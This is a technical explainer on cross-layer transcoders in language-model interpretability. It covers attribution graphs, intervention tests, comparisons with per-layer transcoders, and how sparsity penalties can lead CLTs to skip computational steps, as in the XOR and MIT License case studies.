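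Suppose seven MLPs write the same feature, each with strength 1, and $c = \lambda = 1$. The cross-layer transcoder's sparsity penalty is $7\tanh(1) \approx 5.3$ for seven separate latents, but only $\tanh(\sqrt 7) \approx 0.99$ for one latent that writes to all seven layers. The crosscoder penalty that sums the norms is the same in both cases.

The sparsity penalty in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is smaller when one feature writes to several layers than when each layer uses its own feature. This should help a CLT gather the parts of a feature in cross-layer superposition. The smaller penalty can also encourage it to skip the intermediate steps of a computation, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues.

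### The replacement model

A replacement model uses the CLT's predictions in place of every MLP's output and computes attention as usual. The CLT was trained only on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model its errors at earlier layers alter the activations it receives at later ones, so the errors can build up.

With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50 percent of cases. Ameisen and colleagues averaged this over a filtered set of test prompts, keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. The filter removes both the original model's mistakes and the easy cases, so the figure isn't an agreement rate for ordinary text.

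The general replacement model's predictions differ from the original model's too often for it to explain one particular output. Each prompt therefore gets its own local replacement model. Unlike the general model, it reuses the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and it adds the CLT's error, $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, back in as a constant at every layer and token.

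With the error terms added, the local replacement model reproduces all of the original model's activations and outputs exactly. This would be true of any CLT, even one that always predicted zero, so it doesn't show that the CLT is good. Better tests are how little of the computation passes through the error terms and whether the local model still behaves like the original when someone changes its activations.

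### How an edge gets its weight

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produces one output. Its nodes are the active latents, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. With attention patterns and normalization fixed, the direct path from one latent to another is linear, so an exact formula gives the weight of each edge. For a source latent $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and a target latent $t$ at a later layer $\ell_t$, it is

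$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \big(d_s^{\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_\ell\, e_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^\ell$ its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the vector changes on its way from the source's token and layer to the target's. It includes every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, but none through other MLPs.

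For example, a source latent at layer 1 might have activation 2, with a target latent at layer 4 on the same token. The source's decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 have dot products of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with the target's encoder vector. These add up to 1, so if we ignore attention and normalization, the edge has weight $2 \times 1 = 2$. In a graph of per-layer transcoders, some of this effect would pass through other latents at layers 2 and 3.

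The edges into a latent add up to its input before the JumpReLU. If the target receives 2.0 from the source latent, 0.5 from a token embedding, −0.3 from another latent and 0.4 from an error term, its input is 2.6. A researcher can trace the source latent's contribution further back, but not the error term's.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these rescaled edges, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

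$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, which typically leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges. Because influence is calculated from absolute values, two inputs that cancel each other still count as influential.

One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph's three main routes start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through latents that promote each word's first letter, and end at latents that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph holds fixed.

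### Shorter paths and fewer dead ends

The figures most often used to compare CLTs with PLTs come from the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents on each side. Most of these figures describe a single graph.

| Measure | CLT | PLTs | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same next token as the original | 50% | lower | average over the filtered test set |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 | paths in the graphs for one prompt, a capital-city analogy |
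| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 | graphs for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via" |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 | graphs for the same prompt as completeness |

Ameisen and colleagues also found that the CLT scored better than PLTs on average across a set of 260 prompts. Moving from PLTs to a CLT improved the scores more than any other change in method. Language-model judges rated the CLT's latents easier to interpret than the PLTs', and both far easier than individual neurons.

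The CLT in the table has about five times as many parameters as the PLTs with the same number of latents. Over 17 layers, each CLT latent has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors, whereas each PLT latent has one of each. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others.

They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-center graphics processor. Training a CLT with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours, partly because it would use three times as many tokens.

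### The Copenhagen chain

The analogy about Zagreb and Copenhagen is the clearest example of a shorter path. Its PLT graph has a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the CLT graph replaces with latents at layer 1. The stream at layer 1 already contains enough information to predict what the later MLPs write about Copenhagen, so the early latents can have decoder vectors for the later layers.

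This makes the graph easier to trace, but it hides the exchange between the Copenhagen and Denmark latents. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn that the CLT's causal structure differs from the model's, and that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful if the model has this exchange.

The two-MLP example shows when the difference would matter. MLP 1 writes $0.6\,\phi$, MLP 2 adds $0.4\,\phi$, and the CLT uses one layer-1 latent for both. Now suppose an experimenter removes half of the feature between the two MLPs, which leaves $0.3\,\phi$:

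- If MLP 2 amplifies what it reads, it now adds only $0.2\,\phi$, for a total of $0.5\,\phi$. The CLT latent read the stream before the change, so it still adds $0.4\,\phi$ and predicts $0.7\,\phi$.
- If MLP 2 computes its share independently from the tokens, as in cross-layer superposition, it still adds $0.4\,\phi$. The total is $0.7\,\phi$, and the CLT is right.

A PLT can also make the opposite error, where its graph shows amplification that the model doesn't perform. By layer 2 the stream already contains $\phi$, and the transcoder for MLP 2 may learn to predict the extra $0.4\,\phi$ from the existing $\phi$, even if the real MLP computes it from the tokens. So the seven-step chain doesn't prove that the model amplifies Copenhagen, which may be why the warning is conditional.

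### Counting the same effect twice

Merging layers into one latent also complicates steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a latent and watch what the model does. If MLP 2 amplifies the feature, running the original model and adding the latent's decoder vector for each layer at that layer adds too much. The researchers add $0.6\,\phi$ at layer 1, MLP 2 responds to it by adding $0.4\,\phi$ as usual, and the researchers then add the latent's own $0.4\,\phi$ for layer 2. The stream ends up with $1.4\,\phi$ instead of $1.0\,\phi$.

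The excess grows with the number of layers. Suppose a feature starts at strength 1 and each of the next ten MLPs increases it by 10 percent, so that it normally reaches 2.6. Also adding the decoder vectors at every layer would bring it to about 5.0. In cross-layer superposition there would be no excess, because the later MLPs don't respond to what the earlier ones wrote. The overshoot in a steering experiment therefore depends on which pattern the latent stands for, which researchers usually don't know.

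Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what each MLP in that range should output after the change, and hold the outputs at those values. This prevents MLPs inside the range from responding to the change and adding to it, so only the layers after the range respond freely.

This also removes any real indirect effects within the range. Iterative patching, which recomputes the latents at each layer, would keep those effects but let reconstruction errors build up.

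### How well the graphs predict interventions

Constrained patching lets researchers test a graph against the original model. Suppose a graph shows latent A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the output token. Suppressing A will weaken B almost automatically, because the experiment reproduces the linear effect that the edge between them represents. The test of the graph is therefore whether C and the output also change.

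In the case studies, interventions on latents usually had the effects the graphs predicted. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. Doing the same to the latents for a number ending in 9 should then have given a last digit of 2, as in 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91.

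These tests are fairly lenient because they usually change whole groups of latents, check only the direction of the effect, and use the range of layers where the effect is largest. To change the output, the researchers often had to push latents to negative multiples of their normal activation instead of switching them off. They suspect that the latents capture only part of each mechanism.

A broader test removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. A latent's influence on the output also predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

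In the most demanding test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. They made the same change to both at a single token and compared how the activations shifted at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, the error would be 0.36 even if the shift were the ideal size, so most of the error at this layer comes from a difference in direction.

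The errors compound over more layers. The direction of the shift gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. One suspected cause is that the local replacement model keeps the normalization factors fixed, while in the original model they change with the activations and limit the size of the shift.

PLTs did about as well as the CLT here. Their shifts had similar directions to the CLT's. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest PLTs it then grew slightly faster. So a much higher replacement score doesn't mean that a CLT is much more faithful, because the score measures how much of a graph can be traced back to the prompt, not whether the traced paths are correct.

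### Twelve ways to say "during"

Sharing latents across layers removes copies of a feature at different depths, but the CLT can still split a feature by context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found latents that were active on some of the prompts, but none that was active on all twelve. Latents tended to be less general in larger CLTs.

The same thing happens within one graph. In the acronym example, three latents respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for the output. The researchers therefore group such latents by hand. They tried to automate this by clustering latents with similar decoder vectors or similar edges, but no method worked for all the groups they needed. CLTs were meant to remove the need to group latents after training. They largely do this for copies of a latent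 across layers, but latents split by context still need to be grouped.

Splitting can also hide a simpler computation. According to the report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show many separate latents that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. These graphs may describe each sum correctly without showing the general rule.

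### What the graphs leave out

Error terms sometimes dominate a graph. When Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled text was an error term, so nobody could trace what had activated the latents for refusal.

The graph also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph correctly shows that the earlier "Sally" caused this, but not that an attention head selected it because it followed an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label of the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A CLT that predicted every MLP's output perfectly would have the same gap.

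A graph also covers only one prompt. To describe connections that hold on all prompts, Ameisen and colleagues use the virtual weights between latents, which they get by leaving the activation, attention and normalization out of the edge formula. Because millions of latents share one residual stream, nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. In a sample of 1,000 latents and about 150 million tokens, even the largest 0.0001% of positive weights included many between latents that were never active on the same token.

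Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two latents are active together removes much of this interference and makes the connections easier to interpret. But it makes some pairs with almost no direct connection seem important, and it misses latents that matter because they keep others inactive.

### Open CLTs and cheaper designs

Anthropic did not release its CLTs or the code to train them, so other groups built their own. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows program released Circuit Tracer, a library that computes attribution graphs for open models, first with PLTs and later also with CLTs. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote separate implementations. In the report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, CLTs still had higher replacement scores than PLTs on GPT-2 when both had the same number of parameters, and results on Llama 3.2 1B were similar.

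The report also tests whether a design with fewer parameters can work as well as a CLT. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that most of a CLT's benefit might come from linear maps between layers, shared by all latents, so that each latent would not need its own decoder vector for every later layer. Skip transcoders come close to this idea. They are PLTs with an added linear path from the MLP's input to its output, which lets earlier latents contribute to later MLPs' outputs.

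On GPT-2, the linear path reduced reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score, possibly because it also carries forward errors from earlier layers. On the Llama model, skip transcoders had a smaller advantage over ordinary PLTs than CLTs did.

Another design, the incremental CLT, gives each latent an encoder at every layer and sums their outputs, so a latent's activation can change with depth. This seems well suited to features that form gradually. On its own, the design did no better than PLTs with the same number of parameters, but with an added linear path it matched CLTs of equal size. The groups had not yet worked out why.

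The Gemma Scope 2 CLTs, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, cover every layer and have about 256,000 or 512,000 latents. McDougall and colleagues compared them with single-layer transcoders by plotting how many latents it takes to account for a given share of the influence in a graph. The CLTs needed fewer, and adding a linear path helped both kinds. The comparison used only one prompt, another acronym prompt. Graphs also score better on this measure when they concentrate influence in a few latents, whether or not the model works that way.

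*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library for training CLTs. The team used it to train a CLT with about a million latents for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The team reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama. These are higher than the 0.61 and 0.80 in the table above, but come from smaller models and different prompts, so they don't show that the CLTs are better.

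They also found that training directly for a high replacement score was unstable. Large open CLTs remain rare, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of training them.

### Proteins, images and rhymes

The largest reported advantage for a CLT comes from a protein model. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) studied ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer for amino acid sequences. They replaced its MLPs with a CLT or with PLTs, held the attention outputs at their original values, and used the predicted output of the last MLP for two tasks.

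| Task | Original model | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing a protein's family (F1 score) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Predicting the effect of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The advantage is large on one task and small on the other. Part of it may come from the comparison itself, which allows both methods the same number of active latents at each layer. The last PLT has to build its output from the latents at its own layer alone, whereas the CLT can also use those at the five earlier layers. When Tsui and colleagues let attention respond to the replaced MLPs, performance dropped substantially as errors built up.

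How much a CLT uses its cross-layer decoders can also depend on the token. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* measured this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On tokens for image patches, latents mostly helped to predict the MLP output at their own layer. On the token that represents the whole image, the predictions drew on latents from many earlier layers. If language models show similar differences, an average over all tokens would understate how useful the cross-layer decoders are on some tokens and overstate it on others.

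A test on poetry shows how much the results can depend on the particular CLT. In a companion study to Ameisen and colleagues' work, Haiku appeared to plan its rhymes. Latents for a possible rhyme word were active at the line break, before the line began, and injecting a different word there made Haiku end the line with it in 70 percent of 25 poems.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar intervention with six open CLTs on four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the line break never changed the rhyme. Steering had an effect only at or next to the last token before the rhyme word, when the model was about to produce that word.

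The CLTs may not be the cause of this. Jacopin also replaced the entire residual stream at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme, without using any CLT. This changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, so these small models may not plan their rhymes at the line break. The latents also came from a search for decoder vectors that promote rhyme words, rather than from attribution graphs, so the search could have missed latents that represent a plan in some other way.

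The strength of the effect did depend on the CLT. On Qwen3-0.6B, with the same target rhyme, one CLT raised the injected word's probability to 0.9 percent and another to only 0.00015 percent, about a 6,000-fold difference. Even within a single CLT, injecting a different latent changed the increase in probability from 3.5-fold to almost 34,000-fold. A failed steering experiment with one latent from one CLT is therefore weak evidence about what the model itself computes.

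## How cross-layer transcoders can skip steps the model takes

A transcoder is mechanistically faithful to the extent that it reaches an MLP's outputs by the same steps as the MLP. A single-layer transcoder can already be unfaithful, and cross-layer decoders add a new way to be unfaithful, because a latent at an early layer can directly predict the result of a later step.

### One memorized input

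Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two neurons per input are enough, because

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs with a tanh sparsity penalty finds almost exactly these neurons.

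Olah then made one input vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. The layer treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder learned a latent that contributes

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

This latent detects $p$ and outputs $p$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, its activation is $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$ and zero when only one of the three inputs is on. On $p$, it replaces three latents, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The ordinary latents for these three inputs rotated so that they stay inactive on $p$.

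The damage appears on inputs that are rare in training. Suppose the latent for the first input now responds to $x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3$, and the other two latents have changed in the same way. On the input $(1, 1, 0, \dots)$, the layer outputs $(1, 1, 0, \dots)$, but the memorizing latent is inactive and the rotated latents produce only $(0.5, 0.5, 0, \dots)$.

Whether a memorizing latent forms depends on the product of how often the input repeats and how strong the sparsity penalty is. Real training text contains many repeated passages, so these latents could easily form in practice. A memorizing latent is correct when the language model has also memorized the passage, but the transcoder can learn one even when the model hasn't.

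### Comparing derivatives

Comparing Jacobians can reveal the difference. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describe how a small change in each input affects each output. At $p$, the true layer's Jacobian for the first three inputs is the identity matrix, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorizing latent gives a three-by-three block of ones, so someone relying on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first output is high partly because of the second and third inputs.

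Olah therefore tried adding a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 ,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between all entries. In the example it equals 6, from six off-diagonal entries that should be 0 and are 1. Full Jacobians are expensive to compute, but multiplying both by the same random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, this Jacobian matching removed the memorizing latent and left the other latents slightly rotated.

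Matching the MLP's Jacobian has limits, partly because a transcoder can do it artificially, using latents with large weights and very negative biases that produce large derivatives while barely activating. An exact match may also be the wrong goal for a model in superposition. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects its activation to produce one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones from those other features. If each small component is a third the size of the large one, a transcoder that captured the feature perfectly and ignored the rest would have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the MLP's Jacobian.

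Transcoders on real models can score much lower than that. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a similarity of about 0.3 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of that similarity came from latents whose encoder and decoder closely match a single neuron in the MLP. The remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05.

Adding latents may not bring a transcoder's Jacobian closer to the MLP's. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues tested transcoders on an 18-layer model and found that the similarity seemed to fall as the transcoders grew. Part of the gap is unavoidable because each active latent adds a matrix of rank one, so 50 active latents can't match a Jacobian of much higher rank. Their replacement for the MLP, a set of linear maps of which only a few are active at once, doesn't have this restriction and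 scored substantially higher.

Low reconstruction error doesn't rule out the problem either. *Sparse Transformer* uses a testbed where the true output directions are known. A single-layer transcoder had a normalized error of 0.01, but its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45 degrees.

A per-layer transcoder can diverge only to a limited extent from the model's computation, because it has to predict each MLP's output from that MLP's own input. Olah compares this constraint to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably forces them to be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder also has to predict every MLP's output, but it can use the input to a much earlier MLP.

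### A circuit with two steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows what can follow from this. The team built a small network by hand that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is +1 or −1, and an XOR is true when its two inputs differ. MLP 1 has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

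If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The same goes for $g$ and $h$ with $c$ and $d$. MLP 2 has a single neuron that combines the results:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

All nine values have their own direction in the residual stream, so there is no interference between them.

For the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$, MLP 1 computes $e = 1$, $h = 1$ and $f = g = 0$. MLP 2 then computes $i = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, so the whole expression is true. If we change $c$ to 1, $h$ drops to zero and MLP 2 outputs $1 - 1 = 0$.

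The team trained a CLT and PLTs on all 16 possible inputs, with up to 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly, with about two latents active per input. But under enough sparsity pressure, the CLT stopped using latents at MLP 2 and predicted that MLP's output entirely from latents that read the four original inputs.

This is possible because one nonlinear step can recognize a complete set of inputs. For example,

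$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

is 1 on the input we just traced and 0 on the other 15. A latent with this activation can write $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ through its decoder for MLP 1, and $i = 1$ through its decoder for MLP 2. The trained CLT had four such latents, one for each input on which the expression is true. Four more detected when one of the XORs was false and set the corresponding intermediate values to zero. Together they formed a lookup table.

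The PLT for MLP 2 learned the real second step. Its encoder had nonzero weights only on $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and it activated only when both XORs were true. The PLT could instead have built a lookup table from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, which are still in the residual stream after MLP 1.

Cutting the link between the MLPs confirms that the network has a multi-step circuit. Each of the four intermediate values averages 0.25 over the 16 inputs. If MLP 2 receives these averages instead of the actual values, it always computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 1) = 0$, and the network can no longer recognize a true expression. But the CLT's graph would show MLP 1 and MLP 2 as parallel branches, with arrows from the inputs to the final result and none from the XORs.

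Jacobian matching doesn't easily fix this. On the traced input, the latent above and the real two-step circuit have the same derivatives with respect to the original inputs, so comparing those derivatives wouldn't reveal the missing step. Comparing derivatives with respect to MLP 2's input would reveal it, because the CLT's prediction doesn't depend on that input. But this would also penalize a CLT in a true case of cross-layer superposition, where an early latent correctly takes over a later MLP's share of the computation.

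### Why the loss rewards the shortcut

A shallow network often needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function, which should discourage shortcuts. But a CLT's early latents are already active to predict the early MLPs' outputs. Using them to predict later MLPs' outputs as well requires only extra decoder vectors, which add very little to the sparsity penalty.

The CLT penalty concatenates a latent's decoder vectors before taking the norm, so $N$ vectors of norm 1 have a combined norm of only $\sqrt{N}$. If the vectors belonged to $N$ separate latents, their norms would add up to $N$. For nine layers, the combined norm is 3, while the separate norms add up to 9. A tenth decoder vector would raise the combined norm by only 0.16.

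The tanh makes the difference even larger. The table shows the value of different penalties for nine decoder vectors, with all activations and the constant inside the tanh set to 1.

| Penalty | One latent writing to nine layers | Nine latents writing to one layer each |
|---|---|---|
| Joined norm | 3 | 9 |
| Sum of the layers' norms | 9 | 9 |
| tanh of the joined norm | 0.995 | 6.85 |
| tanh of the summed norms | 1.000 | 6.85 |
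| Sum of a separate tanh for each layer | 6.85 | 6.85 |

A CLT that simply keeps a fixed number of latents doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors, and may even favor them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks each latent by its activation times the norm of its concatenated decoder vectors, then keeps the highest. With equal activations and equal decoder norms at each layer, a latent that writes to nine layers would score three times as high as one that writes to a single layer.

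The same reduction in the penalty means a CLT can replace the Copenhagen chain with a few early latents. The loss is computed the same way whether a latent's decoder vectors belong to one feature or to successive steps. If an early latent can predict two steps accurately enough, using it for both lowers the penalty.

### Activity in the early layers

If real CLTs take such shortcuts, a disproportionate share of their active latents should be in the early layers. The paper with the XOR network tested this on GPT-2 small, comparing a CLT with PLTs. Both were trained on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 latents per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active at each. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. In the PLTs, the number was similar at every layer. The PLTs were also trained jointly, with a single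 combined loss, so joint training alone doesn't explain the difference.

The peak at layer 0 doesn't appear in every model. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and the division of 360 active latents among those layers was learned during training. The middle layers received the most, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16, because their MLP outputs are the hardest to reconstruct. A CLT with JumpReLU peaked at the same layer.

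Active latents were still somewhat concentrated in the early layers. Layer 3 had 13.8 even though its output is easy to reconstruct, while the last layer had only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues think the early layers have more because their latents can easily write to later layers. They didn't train per-layer transcoders for comparison, so it is hard to say how large the effect is.

The other test used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. For several dozen prompts, the XOR team added up how much the latents at each layer contributed to the model's top prediction. The contributions were spread fairly evenly across the layers with PLTs, but nearly all came from layers 0 and 1 with an open CLT.

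Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that skipped no steps could also produce them. Suppose MLP 1 writes $0.6\,\phi$ and MLP 2 writes $0.4\,\phi$. PLTs have an active latent at each layer, so 60 percent of the feature is attributed to layer 1 and 40 percent to layer 2. A CLT can use a single latent at layer 1, so the whole feature is attributed to that layer. This shifts both activity and attribution to the earlier layer, even though the two MLPs may be doing a single step in parallel. The asymmetry shows that the CLT merges work from several layers, but it doesn't show whether that work took several steps.

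Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for another sign of unfaithfulness in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each latent, they calculated what share of its squared decoder norm goes to later layers and how closely its encoder matches a neuron at its own layer. The two measures were negatively correlated at every layer they examined, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Latents that didn't resemble any neuron typically had more than 80 percent of their squared norm in later layers.

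They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the model's computation. This evidence is weak because a latent that correctly captured cross-layer superposition would look similar. It would represent many neurons spread over several MLPs, so there is no reason for its encoder to match a single neuron in the first MLP.

### Two accounts of the MIT License

The XOR team also found a prompt for which the two kinds of transcoder lead to quite different explanations. The MIT License, a short legal text attached to much open-source software, includes the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Given the text through "or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100 percent probability.

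In the PLT graph, two groups of late latents produce this prediction together. One promotes forms of the predicted word, such as "sell", "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Further back, the graph contains latents for the "and/or" construction and for software licenses, and some direct connections from words specific to this license. The team interprets this to mean that Gemma applies its general knowledge of language and adds a small memorized correction.

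The CLT graph also has a latent for "sell" and another that activates on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. But both connect mainly to latents in layers 0 and 1 that identify single tokens or are active nearly all the time. The team found no counterpart to the latents for present-tense verbs. This graph makes it look as if Gemma simply memorized the passage.

To test the verb latents, the team had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The latents activated at the expected place in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. When the team steered two of the latents, at layers 22 and 25, with a strength of −0.7, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on an invented license shifted the prediction to words such as "publishing" and "printing".

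The team argues that it would be justified for a CLT to fold these latents into an early latent for the MIT License only if they were specific to that license. They also work on other texts, so the CLT has lost an intermediate step that the model appears to use.

This is good evidence that Gemma has a direction for the form of the next verb and that changing it affects the output. It is less clear that the model computes "sell" this way when it recites the license. A direction that controls verb forms could change "sell" to "selling" even if the model had retrieved "sell" from memory. We can't treat the PLT as ground truth either, because PLTs can also be unfaithful.

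No one knows the true circuit for this prompt, so the two graphs can't be checked against it. The team acknowledges that the CLT may be right and the PLT may have invented the intermediate structure. A CLT could also lack the verb latents for an ordinary reason, such as having too few latents or a different training recipe. One commenter suggested that this CLT might just have missed this feature. Georg Lange, a team member, replied that this was the point, because the loss encourages CLTs to miss such features. He said the team was working on more case studies.

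### Whether a skipped step matters

Another objection is that unfaithful steps matter only if the replacement makes wrong predictions on new inputs. A commenter therefore suggested testing the XOR example on inputs other than +1 and −1.

We can run this test on an idealized four-latent lookup table like the one above. Take $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$. MLP 1 computes $e = 2$ and leaves the other three values at zero, so MLP 2 outputs $2 - 1 = 1$. All four of the table's latents are zero, so it predicts 0. A transcoder that copied both of the network's steps would correctly predict 1.

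Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should also behave like the model on new data, but he considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, one program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school. If both are correct for all numbers, comparing their answers would not reveal that they work differently.

The commenter's criterion seems sufficient if the only goal is to predict outputs, but it isn't enough to tell whether a model worked out an answer in steps or retrieved it, which is one of the team's aims. It also fails for interventions, since the CLT's prediction wouldn't change if an experimenter changed $e$ between the two MLPs.

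Another commenter suggested that a CLT with latents at just one layer could be faithful in this example, because a single MLP can compute the whole function. Lange replied that this would reproduce the model's answers but not its two-step circuit.

The example's small size is a more serious limitation. With 16 possible inputs, a lookup table needs only a few latents. Language models receive far too many inputs for a complete table, so a CLT for a language model may have to learn more of the intermediate steps. As in Olah's example, we would then expect shortcuts mainly on common or repeated inputs, such as the MIT License. But Lange mentions that CLTs fail on memorized sequences. The team had expected these to be the easiest case and couldn't yet explain the failure.

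### Proposed repairs

The team thinks the most promising near-term fix is to add up the norms of each layer's decoder vector, instead of joining the vectors and taking a single norm. The penalty for the latent that writes to nine layers would then be 9 instead of 3, the same as the total for nine separate latents.

The team hadn't tried this, but a commenter who trained CLTs on Qwen 3 models had. The distribution of active latents across layers stayed much the same. Decoder norms varied more, which made it harder to choose the constant inside the tanh.

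The effect was probably small because the tanh is already almost flat for the nine-layer latent. As the table above shows, putting the summed norm inside the tanh raises that latent's penalty only from 0.995 to 1.000. Removing the discount would require a separate tanh for each layer, which raises the penalty to 6.85, but this would also remove the discount for features that several layers really do write together. Crosscoders with a summed penalty still share latents across layers, however, so a CLT might keep some of its advantage.

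Penalizing each layer's norm separately wouldn't favor the correct circuit in the XOR network. The latent for the traced input writes $e$ and $h$ with a norm of 1.41 and $i$ with a norm of 1. Leaving out the tanh, its penalty is 1.73 with a joined norm and 2.41 with separate norms. Using one latent for $e$ and $h$ at MLP 1 and another for $i$ at MLP 2 would also give a penalty of 2.41, so the penalty would be the same whether or not the transcoder skips MLP 2. A fully faithful version, with a latent each for $e$, $h$ and $i$, has a penalty of 3. The remaining reduction, from 3 to 2.41, comes from memorizing a combination of inputs within one layer, which a PLT can do too.

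Another proposal is to limit each latent to a window of, say, five layers. In an 80-layer model, this reduces the number of pairs of reading and writing layers from 3,240 to about 390, so training would take much less compute. It would also prevent the longest shortcuts, such as a jump from the first layers to the last. But the two steps of the XOR circuit are in neighboring layers, so any window that covers both would still let the CLT skip one.

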